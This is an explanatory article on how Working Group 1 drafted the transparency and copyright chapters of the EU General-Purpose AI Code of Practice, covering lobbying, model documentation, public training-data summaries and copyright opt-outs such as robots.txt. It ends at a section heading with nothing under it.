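# Working Group 1 of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: the transparency and copyright chapters

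## Who wrote the two chapters, and how the drafting went

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary guide to part of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published the Code's final text on 10 July 2025. The Code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider, meaning every company that places such a model on the EU market. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

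The four researchers who led Working Group 1 wrote the transparency and copyright chapters. The Commission's AI Office set up this group and three others for the drafting, organised the process, and now supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models.

### What the law left to the Code

Article 53(1) of the AI Act puts four duties on providers. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes the first three in full. In short, a provider must:

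- (a) write technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it and how it scored in evaluations, keep this up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- (b) give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and can meet their own obligations under the Act;
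- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- (d) publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the file for regulators, and Annex XII the minimum for downstream providers. Both include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, licence, and some information about training data. Only Annex XI covers the design of the training process, the computing power and the energy consumption, while the external hardware and software the model works with appear only in Annex XII.

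Article 53(2), which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes, exempts open-source models from duties (a) and (b). To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. The provider must still produce the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

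These provisions are brief. "Information on the data", for example, could mean a paragraph or an inventory of websites. Article 56 therefore tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code that fills in the detail, and the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) describes how this works. The duties bind every provider, but a provider can show that it meets them either through the Code or by other adequate means. All three drafts state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, assess whether the finished text is adequate. The Commission may then give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. If the Code had failed the assessment, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

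The call gave Working Group 1 all four duties, including the public summary of training content. But the AI Office developed the summary template itself, alongside the Code, so the two chapters detail only duties (a), (b) and (c).

### Text and data mining, and the opt-out

Duty (c) depends on the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Copying a protected work normally requires permission from the rightsholder, the owner of copyright or a related right, such as an author, a publisher or a record label. Assembling training data means copying a very large number of works. Article 4 of the directive contains an exception for text and data mining. It lets anyone copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not reserved the right.

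That reservation, under Article 4(3), is the opt-out. A publisher who does nothing has permitted the copying. A publisher who opts out in an appropriate manner has not, and an AI company then needs a licence. For material on the open web the opt-out has to be something a machine can read, and the most familiar candidate is robots.txt, a file on a website that tells automated crawlers which pages they may fetch. (Mining for scientific research falls under a separate rule, and rightsholders cannot opt out of that.)

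The AI Act also requires providers to have a policy that identifies and respects opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". According to the Act's recitals, this duty applies to any provider selling in the EU, wherever it did the copying. The drafters therefore had to say what counts as a valid opt-out and how hard a company must look for one, and both AI companies and rightsholders had money at stake in the answers.

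### The four drafters

The AI Office split Working Group 1 in two and gave each half a co-chair and a vice-chair. The Commission described all four in *Meet the Chairs*, a notice of 30 September 2024 that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted.

Nuria Oliver, co-chair for transparency, directs the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, a Spanish research institute. She has a doctorate in AI from MIT and 25 years of research experience in universities, industry and non-profits, and was an independent board member of Spain's AI supervisory agency. Her vice-chair, Rishi Bommasani, led work on the societal impact of general-purpose models at a Stanford research centre. Alexander Peukert, co-chair for copyright, is a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt who had chaired the European Copyright Society the year before. His vice-chair, Céline Castets-Renard, is a law professor at the University of Ottawa who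 works on AI, privacy, digital copyright and platform regulation.

The chairs came through the same open call as everyone else. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer, and the AI Office chose among them by expertise, ability to run a process of this kind, and independence. It also wanted a spread of countries and a balance of men and women. The written rules on independence were strict. A chair could have no financial or other interest that might affect impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the drafting. Outsiders could not count on seeing these declarations, because the AI Office said only that they and the chairs' CVs "might be made publicly available". The job was unpaid and ran from September 2024 to April 2025, with weekly commitments and some intensive stretches.

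### From the call to the final text

The call for applications went out on 30 July 2024 together with a public consultation, and applications closed on 25 August. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) records nearly 1,000 people at the online opening meeting on 30 September. The plan was for three drafting rounds, with participants commenting in meetings or in writing within two weeks.

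The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and described itself as "light in detail". It contained a page or two of copyright measures, a table that turned the annex items into short instructions, and open questions to readers about how much further to go. Participants had until 28 November to comment.

The chairs had about three weeks to review 354 written submissions before the second draft came out on 19 December. This draft was much more concrete than the first. In the transparency part, an itemised list replaced a general request for information on training data, and included even the names of a provider's web crawlers. The chairs warned that they had not had time to deal with everything, and that an unchanged passage might be one they had not reached.

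The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025 and arrived on 11 March. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the second draft, attributes the delay to the chairs, who wanted more time on the text. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the obligations for all providers to two commitments, one on documentation and one on a copyright policy, and moved the detail into separate documents. It also introduced the Model Documentation Form, a single form for recording what a provider must document.

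The third draft also dropped the key performance indicators, which were meant to be concrete tests, ideally numbers, by which the AI Office could tell whether a company had carried out a measure. In its call, the AI Office had asked for objectives, measures and, "as appropriate", such indicators. The first draft reserved a place for them at the bottom of its hierarchy but mostly left it empty. The second included some examples, which the chairs labelled preliminary, but none in its transparency section. In the third, the chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version. Their drafting plan gives no other reason. The change is equally consistent with the general shortening of the text and with companies wanting fewer fixed tests. In the chairs' own scheme, commitments could be general because indicators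 would supply the evidence of compliance. Without indicators, more depends on what the AI Office later accepts.

The AI Act called for the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the final version did not appear until 10 July, just over three weeks before the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) adds that the AI Office can enforce those rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed that the Code was adequate.

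Official participation figures differ. The July 2025 release gives over 1,000 stakeholders, while a European Commission question-and-answer page gives over 1,400 participants, including member state representatives. That page also lists over 1,600 written submissions, whereas the chairs' reported figures add up to 1,117: 427 for the consultation, 354 for the first draft and 336 for the second. The last round, which is not in that total, must account for some of the difference, and the way of counting may account for more. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher who requested the records through the public website AsktheEU, listed roughly 229 general feedback forms on the second draft and another 150 for Working Group 2 alone. Together these exceed the 336 the chairs reported, so some people probably filed several forms and the totals depend on whether one counts forms or senders.

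### Who got into the room

Much of the anger about the process concerned the separate workshops that providers had with the chairs in every drafting round, in addition to the working groups. The AI Office had announced these workshops from the start. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies them on the grounds that providers are the main addressees of the Code under Article 56. The workshops ran under Chatham House rules, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it, and the AI Office promised minutes to everyone in the plenary.

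Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the arrangement using interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published on 30 April 2025, fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for these workshops. Some 350 other organisations had no access, and sources told the investigators that participants never received the minutes. In the ordinary working group meetings, people could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, voted on them, and reacted to speakers with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of the individual participants but did not get one, so she started writing down the names she saw on the screen to find allies.

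The Commission rejected the charge. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes its spokesperson, who denied any "structural favouring" and insisted that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements of provider-only workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He saw the process as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all, and the Commission included it anyway while giving providers direct access. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but headcount is a poor measure of how much time each group spent with the drafters.

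Carvalho's request lists five sets of minutes among the Commission's documents, so the minutes seem to exist. This doesn't show whether participants received them at the time.

The chairs responded to some of this by planning extra workshops for civil society and downstream companies when the third draft came out. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 was unimpressed because the chairs were by then telling participants that only minor changes were possible. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that Reporters Without Borders had lost patience by early April and left the consultations.

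A second complaint concerned the consultants. The AI Office had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies to support the drafting. Wavestone had a contract to help roll out Microsoft's Copilot in French companies, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the two campaign groups took this to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. A professor of public management told the investigators that such commercial ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The consultants' tasks matter more than these ties. Insiders said the consultants handled event logistics and communications, but also reviewed or summarised the written comments that fed into the drafts. Arguments could have been lost in the summaries, although nobody has shown that any were.

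### Lobbying, Washington and the calls for delay

Large technology companies objected to the drafts openly and early. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued in papers to member states that its requirements went beyond the AI Act. Both also complained that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof by making them prove their own compliance.

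The third draft moved in their direction. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the versions and found, among other softenings, that a duty to check third-party datasets for copyright problems had become a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them. The cause of this change can be plausibly inferred but not confirmed, because the chairs credited stakeholder feedback in general for their revisions and had hundreds of submissions on the second draft to choose from. The first draft had already spoken of "reasonable" due diligence and "reasonable" measures against infringing output, so on these points the chairs seem to have strengthened the text in the second draft and then weakened it in the third, rather than weakening it steadily.

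The strongest evidence of influence comes from outside Working Group 1. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue for removing large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that the most advanced providers must assess, and the third draft removed it from that list.

In late April the Commission confirmed that the US Mission to the EU had also pushed back against the Code, in a letter to the Commission. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Bloomberg reported that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. By then the written comment period on the third draft had been over for about four weeks, and the chairs were finishing the text in private. The letter may have influenced the final version or the missed deadline, but the public record does not connect it to any particular change.

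European companies made a similar demand in early July 2025, a week before the Code came out. In an open letter that became known as the "stop the clock" letter, the heads of several dozen firms, including Airbus, ASML and the French model developer Mistral AI, asked the Commission to suspend key obligations of the AI Act for two years. The rules for general-purpose models still applied from 2 August, as planned.

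### Parliament looks on

Members of the European Parliament had no vote on the Code, which explains some of their irritation with it. In July 2024 a group of them, including Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, wrote to the AI Office to insist that civil society and academia take part (ANSA, *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses*, 2024). Parliament then set up a working group on the Act's implementation, and the chairs presented their work to that group on 11 December.

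In February 2025 Benifei told a parliamentary committee that he still had "serious concerns" about transparency of training data and its accessibility for downstream companies, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. Those concerns fell squarely within Working Group 1's remit. The better-known protest, a month later, was about the safety chapter. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), negotiators of the AI Act told Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, that the third draft had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary for the most advanced models, which they wrote was never the lawmakers' intention.

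Benifei and his co-chair, Michael McNamara, welcomed the final text and urged all providers to sign it. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they also acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had put considerable pressure on the drafting.

One MEP's complaint about the transparency chapter continued after the drafting ended. The MEP had objected that the AI Act requires providers to keep information on a model's energy consumption up to date, while the Code seems to excuse them in certain circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole and had no power to amend it. The MEP took this to the European Ombudswoman, who opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). She asked the Commission to explain why it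 believes it cannot assess individual elements of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If the Commission is right, a provision written by four unpaid experts could stand even if it fell short of the Act, as long as the rest of the Code was good enough.

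## Documenting a model under the transparency chapter

The transparency chapter covers the duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b) to keep a file for regulators and to give information to downstream providers. The final text, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has one commitment, to document the model, and three measures for carrying it out. It applies to the providers that have signed up to it.

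### The three measures

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to have documented at least everything listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time it places a model on the EU market. It can fill in the form or keep the same information in another format. When relevant information changes, such as when the signatory releases an updated version of the model, it must update the record and keep the old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. The European Commission's third draft counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. For a model on sale from 2026 to 2030, a company can therefore delete the old records in 2036 instead of 2040. A company that becomes a provider by fine-tuning someone else's model documents only its own changes.

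Under Measure 1.2, the signatory publishes contact details, normally on its website, and gives downstream providers the items that the form marks for them. Downstream providers can request more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The signatory must then answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days at most, "save for exceptional circumstances". The third draft required an answer only "in a timely manner", so downstream companies gained a specific deadline, although signatories can still protect trade secrets and the Code does not define exceptional circumstances. It is a little unclear whether signatories must provide the downstream items without being asked. Under the form's instructions they should do so proactively, but under the measure they publish contact details that others can use to request them.

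The AI Office receives its part of the documentation only on request, so it has no standing archive of model files. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities go through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another company's model. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. The Commission first demanded information from AI developers in August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

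Under Measure 1.3, signatories check the record's quality and integrity, keep it as evidence of compliance, and protect it from unintended alterations. This is the least detailed of the measures. It encourages signatories to follow "established protocols and technical standards" without naming any, and it provides for no outside check. Ordinary version control and a responsible reviewer would probably be enough to comply.

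### What the form contains

The final *Model Documentation Form* has eight groups of items, with boxes beside each item for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. Many items have a recommended length, from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process. These lengths add up to about 3,000 words, so a completed form is much shorter than a typical technical report.

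The general information covers the model's name, provider, release dates and any earlier model it derives from. The model properties include the architecture, the types of input and output, and the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training. All three recipients get most of this, but only the authorities get the reasons behind the design.

The two groups on distribution and use mainly serve downstream providers, telling them how they can obtain the model, under what type of licence, what they may do with it and what kinds of product it suits. Only these providers get the details of technical integration and of the required hardware and software.

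The other four groups cover how the company made the model, and downstream providers receive much less of this information. The description of the training process goes only to the authorities. On training data, downstream providers learn the types of data, the broad origins (such as web crawling or user data) and how the company processed it. The authorities also learn how the company chose the data, how it obtained rights to data from third parties, and what measures, "if any", it took to address illegal content and bias. A company that took no measures on bias can therefore say so and still complete the form. Only the authorities receive the last two groups, on computing power and energy.

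The third draft's form ended with extra items for models with systemic risk, such as evaluations and adversarial testing. Measure 10.1 of the safety and security chapter now covers these. Article 50 of the Act and a separate code cover another kind of transparency, marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it.

### One model, three recipients

Take an invented text model with 73 billion parameters (7.3×10¹⁰). Its provider trained it once through 14 trillion tokens (1.4×10¹³), the fragments of words that language models process. A common rule of thumb, for models that use all their parameters on every token, is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

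6 × 7.3×10¹⁰ × 1.4×10¹³ ≈ 6.1×10²⁴ operations

Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. The form's example of a benchmark task is generating 100,000 tokens, which comes to about 1.5×10¹⁶ operations. Suppose also that training lasted 70 days and used 4,800 megawatt-hours of electricity.

| Item | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Downstream providers |
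|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3×10¹⁰ | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4×10¹³ | 1×10¹³ | – |
| Training time | 70 days, plus chip-days | 1–3 months | – |
| Training compute | 6.1×10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | – |
| Training energy | 4,800 MWh | 4,800 MWh | – |
| Compute for the benchmark task | 1.5×10¹⁶ | 1.5×10¹⁶ | – |

The coarser figures for tokens, training time and compute are new in the final version. An official at a national authority can still apply the same rule of thumb to the parameter range and the rounded token count to place the training compute between about 3×10²⁴ and 9×10²⁴, which is more precise than the power of ten on the form.

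The energy figures are harder to use. For inference (running the finished model), the form covers computation instead of electricity, because electricity use also depends on other factors. Each provider picks its own benchmark task and hardware, so two companies' numbers may not be comparable. For training, a provider can enter "N/A" if a hardware or computing supplier has not given it critical information, but it must then describe what is missing. This is probably the exception that the MEP complained about to the Ombudswoman. There is also no common method of measurement. As of May 2026, the standards the Commission had requested on energy and resource use had not arrived, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

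### What providers owe the public

Providers do not have to publish any part of the form. Duties (a) and (b) name only authorities and downstream providers as recipients, and a voluntary code for demonstrating compliance cannot add others. The code therefore only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information.

Every provider must publish the training content summary under duty (d), whether or not it has signed the Code. The AI Office released its template on 24 July 2025 with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The provider must post the summary on its website, and wherever else it publicly distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models released before the rules took effect.

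The template requires only broad bands for the amount of data, and the detail about sources varies:

- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links the large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data it used of that type, such as text or images.
- **Licensed data:** it states whether it has commercial licences and for which types of content, but not with whom.
- **Other private datasets:** it names the main ones if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
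- **Scraped websites:** it names its crawlers, describes their behaviour and the content they collected, and lists the most important domains.
- **User and synthetic data:** it describes the services that supplied user data and identifies or describes the AI models that generated synthetic data.

For scraped websites, the provider ranks all domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. If it scraped two million domains, it lists 200,000. A small or medium-sized firm lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so it would list 1,000 of the same two million. An author with a small personal site will rarely appear on either list.

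The rule is also limited to websites that the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that trains on it has to name the archive but not the domains in it.

For the invented model, the summary would show more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A downstream provider could use this and the lower bound of the parameter range to calculate that training took at least 3×10²⁴ operations, even though the form gives it no compute figure.

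### The summaries so far

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a system that uses 242 metrics to give each summary two grades, one for transparency (whether it is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it). By 12 January 2026 they had found only five summaries, mainly from open-source developers. Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model was the only one to fail and that the Swiss public model Apertus did best.

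Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The researchers' institute in Dublin counted 39 that week. By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but did not have it. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, so the prospect of fines probably influenced companies more than the duty itself did.

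The large companies' grades are mediocre. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. Pleias, a small French developer, has an A+ in both for its newest models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists the main defects as of August. Summaries were hard to find, and some used phrases such as "may use" that left unclear whether the company had done anything. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the version, so nobody could look up the pages. No provider listed the websites it crawled.

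These grades are the lab's, not rulings by the AI Office. The count of missing summaries is also preliminary, since one summary can cover several models with the same training data. But any company that runs its own crawlers has little excuse for omitting domain lists, which the template explicitly requires.

### Open-source models

The Act's exemption for open-source models also applies to the three measures. If the invented model qualified and posed no systemic risk, its provider would not have to complete the form. Users could count the parameters in the published weights, but the provider would not have to disclose the exact token count, training compute or energy use to anyone. It would still have to publish the training content summary and have a copyright policy.

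Whether a model is exempt from documentation depends partly on its licence. The form distinguishes free and open-source licences, which let people use, modify and redistribute a model freely, from less permissive ones that restrict certain uses. A company that publishes its model's weights but forbids some uses may therefore still have to document the model.

### Too much disclosure or too little

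Companies object to disclosing more mainly because it could reveal trade secrets. A rival that knew exactly which data a company used and how it filtered them could copy expensive work. Under the Act's recitals, the AI Office is to take trade secrets into account, so the European Commission left the exact mix of data sources out of the template. The objection to the form is weaker because its most sensitive items go only to officials bound to secrecy. Downstream companies get little information about training, probably because they may also be competitors.

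Other critics think too much stays private. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe the template as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such mandates will not produce accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems remain hidden. The form includes some of this, such as the reasons for key design choices in training, but the public has no right to see it.

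*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) compares the aims of disclosure laws with what they require companies to disclose. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular book can't find out from a general description of the dataset. The summary doesn't answer the question either, which is why Parliament has called for an itemised list of works. The Commission's notice recommends a partial, voluntary remedy. If a rightsholder asks about a domain the summary doesn't list, the provider should say whether it scraped protected content there for training.

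### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose publicly. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources behind a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each item independently, and the companies could then respond. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop may come from changes to the test, because 55 indicators were new and others were stricter than before.

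Companies that had signed the Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not, roughly 45 against 34. Wan and colleagues do not attribute this gap to the Code. The Code came out in July 2025, after the companies had prepared their reports, and fines were still a year away. Most of the gap came from information about how people may use the models and what happens after release, not from training data or compute. The transparency chapter also relies mainly on confidential disclosure, so a company could comply fully without raising its score. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

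The gap also depends heavily on individual companies because there are so few of them. Without IBM, which scored 95, it shrinks to about 4 points. The researchers counted xAI, which scored 14, as a signatory although it had signed only part of the Code. Counting it as a non-signatory widens the gap to about 19 points.

The index is more informative about secrecy and open source. IBM earned every point on training data, compute and other resources, so a commercial developer can publish this information and stay in business. IBM is an imperfect test of the trade-secret argument, because it sells to companies that value the assurance this information provides, and its model cost only about $10 million to build. Among developers that publish their weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30. Whether a company publishes its weights is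 therefore a poor guide to how much else it discloses, which is a problem for an exemption that relies on published weights.

A footnote in the paper discloses that Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair for the transparency chapter, is also one of the leaders of the index. As vice-chair, he had an interest in finding that the Code worked, but the paper concludes that it has not done so yet. The overlap is easier to see in the form, which shares items such as "model dependencies" and benchmarked inference with the 2025 index.

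## Collecting training data under the copyright chapter

Companies gather much of their training data with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages and follow the links on them. The first three measures of the copyright chapter mainly govern crawling. In the final text, Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories commit to writing a copyright policy, crawling only what they can lawfully access and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs.

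A signatory that follows every measure in the chapter can show the AI Office that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires, but the chapter's recitals state explicitly that this is not the same as complying with copyright law. A publisher can still sue the signatory for infringement, and the courts will decide the case under the 2019 directive and national law.

The chairs reworded most of the steps between the third draft, which the European Commission released in March 2025, and the final text in July:

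| Step | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | One document, with assigned responsibilities | The same |
| Public summary of the policy | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Paywalls and similar barriers | Do not circumvent | Do not circumvent |
| Pirate sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude | Exclude |
| robots.txt | Obey, including any later version | Obey, including later versions shown to be workable |
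| Other opt-out protocols, if standardised or agreed at EU level | Best efforts to comply | Comply |
| Information about crawlers | Reasonable measures, such as publishing it | Publish it and notify rightsholders of changes automatically |
| Protecting opted-out sites in search | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Datasets gathered by others | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |

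Except for the last entry, everything not marked "encouraged" is a commitment. Overall, the final text is stricter than the third draft about a signatory's own crawling but less strict about data the signatory gets from others.

In March 2025, a coalition of authors', performers' and other rightsholders' organisations said it could not support the third draft because it would do too little to help them enforce their rights. Removing "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" met part of that complaint, but in July the coalition still called the finished Code, together with the Commission's guidelines and the template for training summaries, a missed opportunity. Dropping the dataset measure suited Google and Microsoft, which had lobbied against the copyright rules. No public record links either change to a particular submission.

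### The policy document

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory describes its copyright policy in a single document that covers all its general-purpose models on the EU market. It must also make someone in the organisation responsible for implementing and overseeing the policy. The company decides how senior that person should be. Outsiders see at most a summary, and only if the company chooses to publish one.

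Small companies get less leeway on crawling than they would have had under the third draft, which scaled the whole copyright section to a provider's size and capacities. The recital in the final text scales only the commitments that call for "proportionate measures". None of the crawling commitments uses that phrase, so a start-up's crawler has to obey robots.txt exactly as Google's does.

### Paywalls and pirate sites

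Measure 1.2 turns the exception's condition of lawful access into two rules for crawlers. The first is that they must not circumvent effective technical barriers, such as a paywall or a subscriber login. This rule changed little during drafting.

The second rule, on pirate sites, changed more. The third draft covered "piracy domains", defined as sites that offer infringing content on a commercial scale and have "no substantial legitimate uses". A large platform with some lawful material could have escaped that definition. The final text drops the condition about legitimate uses but requires that, by the time of the crawl, courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area have recognised the site as a persistent and repeated infringer on a commercial scale. A company that crawls a site before this recognition therefore doesn't break the commitment.

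Companies gain certainty because they do not have to judge for themselves whether a site is legal. Rightsholders are at a disadvantage, since a pirate site can move to a new address much faster than a court can rule on it.

An EU website is supposed to carry a regularly updated list of links to the national lists of such sites, to make the rule workable. The first draft relied on the Commission's existing Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. The Code gives no deadline for the new list, and without the list a company would have to follow decisions in 30 countries. It is also unclear whether a company that checks the list but misses a ruling that isn't on it has complied.

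### robots.txt

Measure 1.3 commits signatories to follow the robots.txt protocol as specified by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that writes technical standards for the internet. They must also follow later versions, but only if the IETF "demonstrates" that these are feasible for both AI companies and content providers. The third draft had no such condition. The condition protects companies from future versions they cannot implement, but they could also dispute whether it has been met, because nobody has defined what counts as a demonstration.

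The protocol has two weaknesses as an opt-out. It applies to a location rather than a work, so a publisher's file has no effect on copies elsewhere. It also addresses crawlers by name rather than purpose, so a newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data can do so only if the company uses different names for its search and training crawlers. Opting out of training alone may be getting easier, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training.

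Publishers also worry that they could lose readers from search if they opt out of training. The Code only encourages signatories with search engines to prevent this. The third draft referred to not harming the "findability" of the content, while the final text refers to direct adverse effects on its indexing. A page can be indexed and still appear on the tenth page of results, so the new wording probably covers less.

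Signatories must publish which crawlers they use, how those crawlers handle robots.txt, and what else the signatories do to respect opt-outs. They must also offer automatic notifications when this information changes, for instance through a web feed. This helps rightsholders because they need to know a crawler's name to block it.

### The search for other opt-out protocols

The promise to comply with other protocols is stricter than the "best efforts" wording of the third draft, but it covers only protocols that meet one of two conditions. Either an international or European standards organisation has adopted the protocol, or it is state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders, and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. Until a protocol meets one of these conditions, a signatory can ignore it without breaking the Code.

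A 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) had already found no single standard for opt-outs, according to CMS's *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*. The study distinguished location-based tools, which are attached to a website, from asset-based tools, which are attached to the work itself, for example as metadata in an image file. Unlike robots.txt, an asset-based opt-out can stay with a work when it is copied to another website.

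The Commission consulted on candidate opt-out protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. It planned to publish a list of agreed protocols and review it at least every two years, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. After a workshop on 2 June 2026, CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, urged the AI Office to recognise the IPTC metadata that the industry already embeds in its photographs.

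Technology companies object to this kind of solution. Writing for a project of the industry association CCIA, De Champris (2026) argues in *Copyright & AI* that metadata is easy to alter, that websites routinely strip it, and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. He also rejects TDMRep, a protocol developed by French publishers that lets websites declare that they reserve their mining rights. He thinks it duplicates robots.txt and that requiring it would fragment the web. He wants the Commission to leave the work to bodies such as the IETF.

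The point about stripped metadata is a strong argument against relying on metadata alone, but a weaker one against respecting it where it survives. De Champris also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. During the drafting of the Code, however, providers had their own workshops, and the complaints came from the other side.

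Some rightsholders distrust the list for a different reason. AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, warned against further narrowing signatories' "already limited obligations" and wanted room for solutions suited to each sector. A closed list could narrow those obligations if companies ignored every protocol outside it.

Groups that campaign for open access to knowledge take a different position. Communia, an association that defends the public domain, supports the exception and its opt-out and opposes replacing them with a general duty to license. The think tank Open Future (2026) took part in the consultation and has long favoured public infrastructure for opt-outs. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a common standard and an EU registry.

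The Commission is exploring a registry too. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes a feasibility study on a registry that would use digital fingerprints to recognise works by their content. This could work better for news articles than either kind of existing tool, because a fingerprint does not depend on where the text is or on metadata that is lost when someone copies the words. The registry would still need a way to check that the person registering a work owns it.

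The Commission had hoped for agreement after two workshops. It postponed the second after the disagreement in June, and on 19 October Creative Commons still described the situation as "No agreed standard". So the list of agreed protocols does not seem to exist yet, more than a year after companies promised to follow it.

### Data that someone else collected

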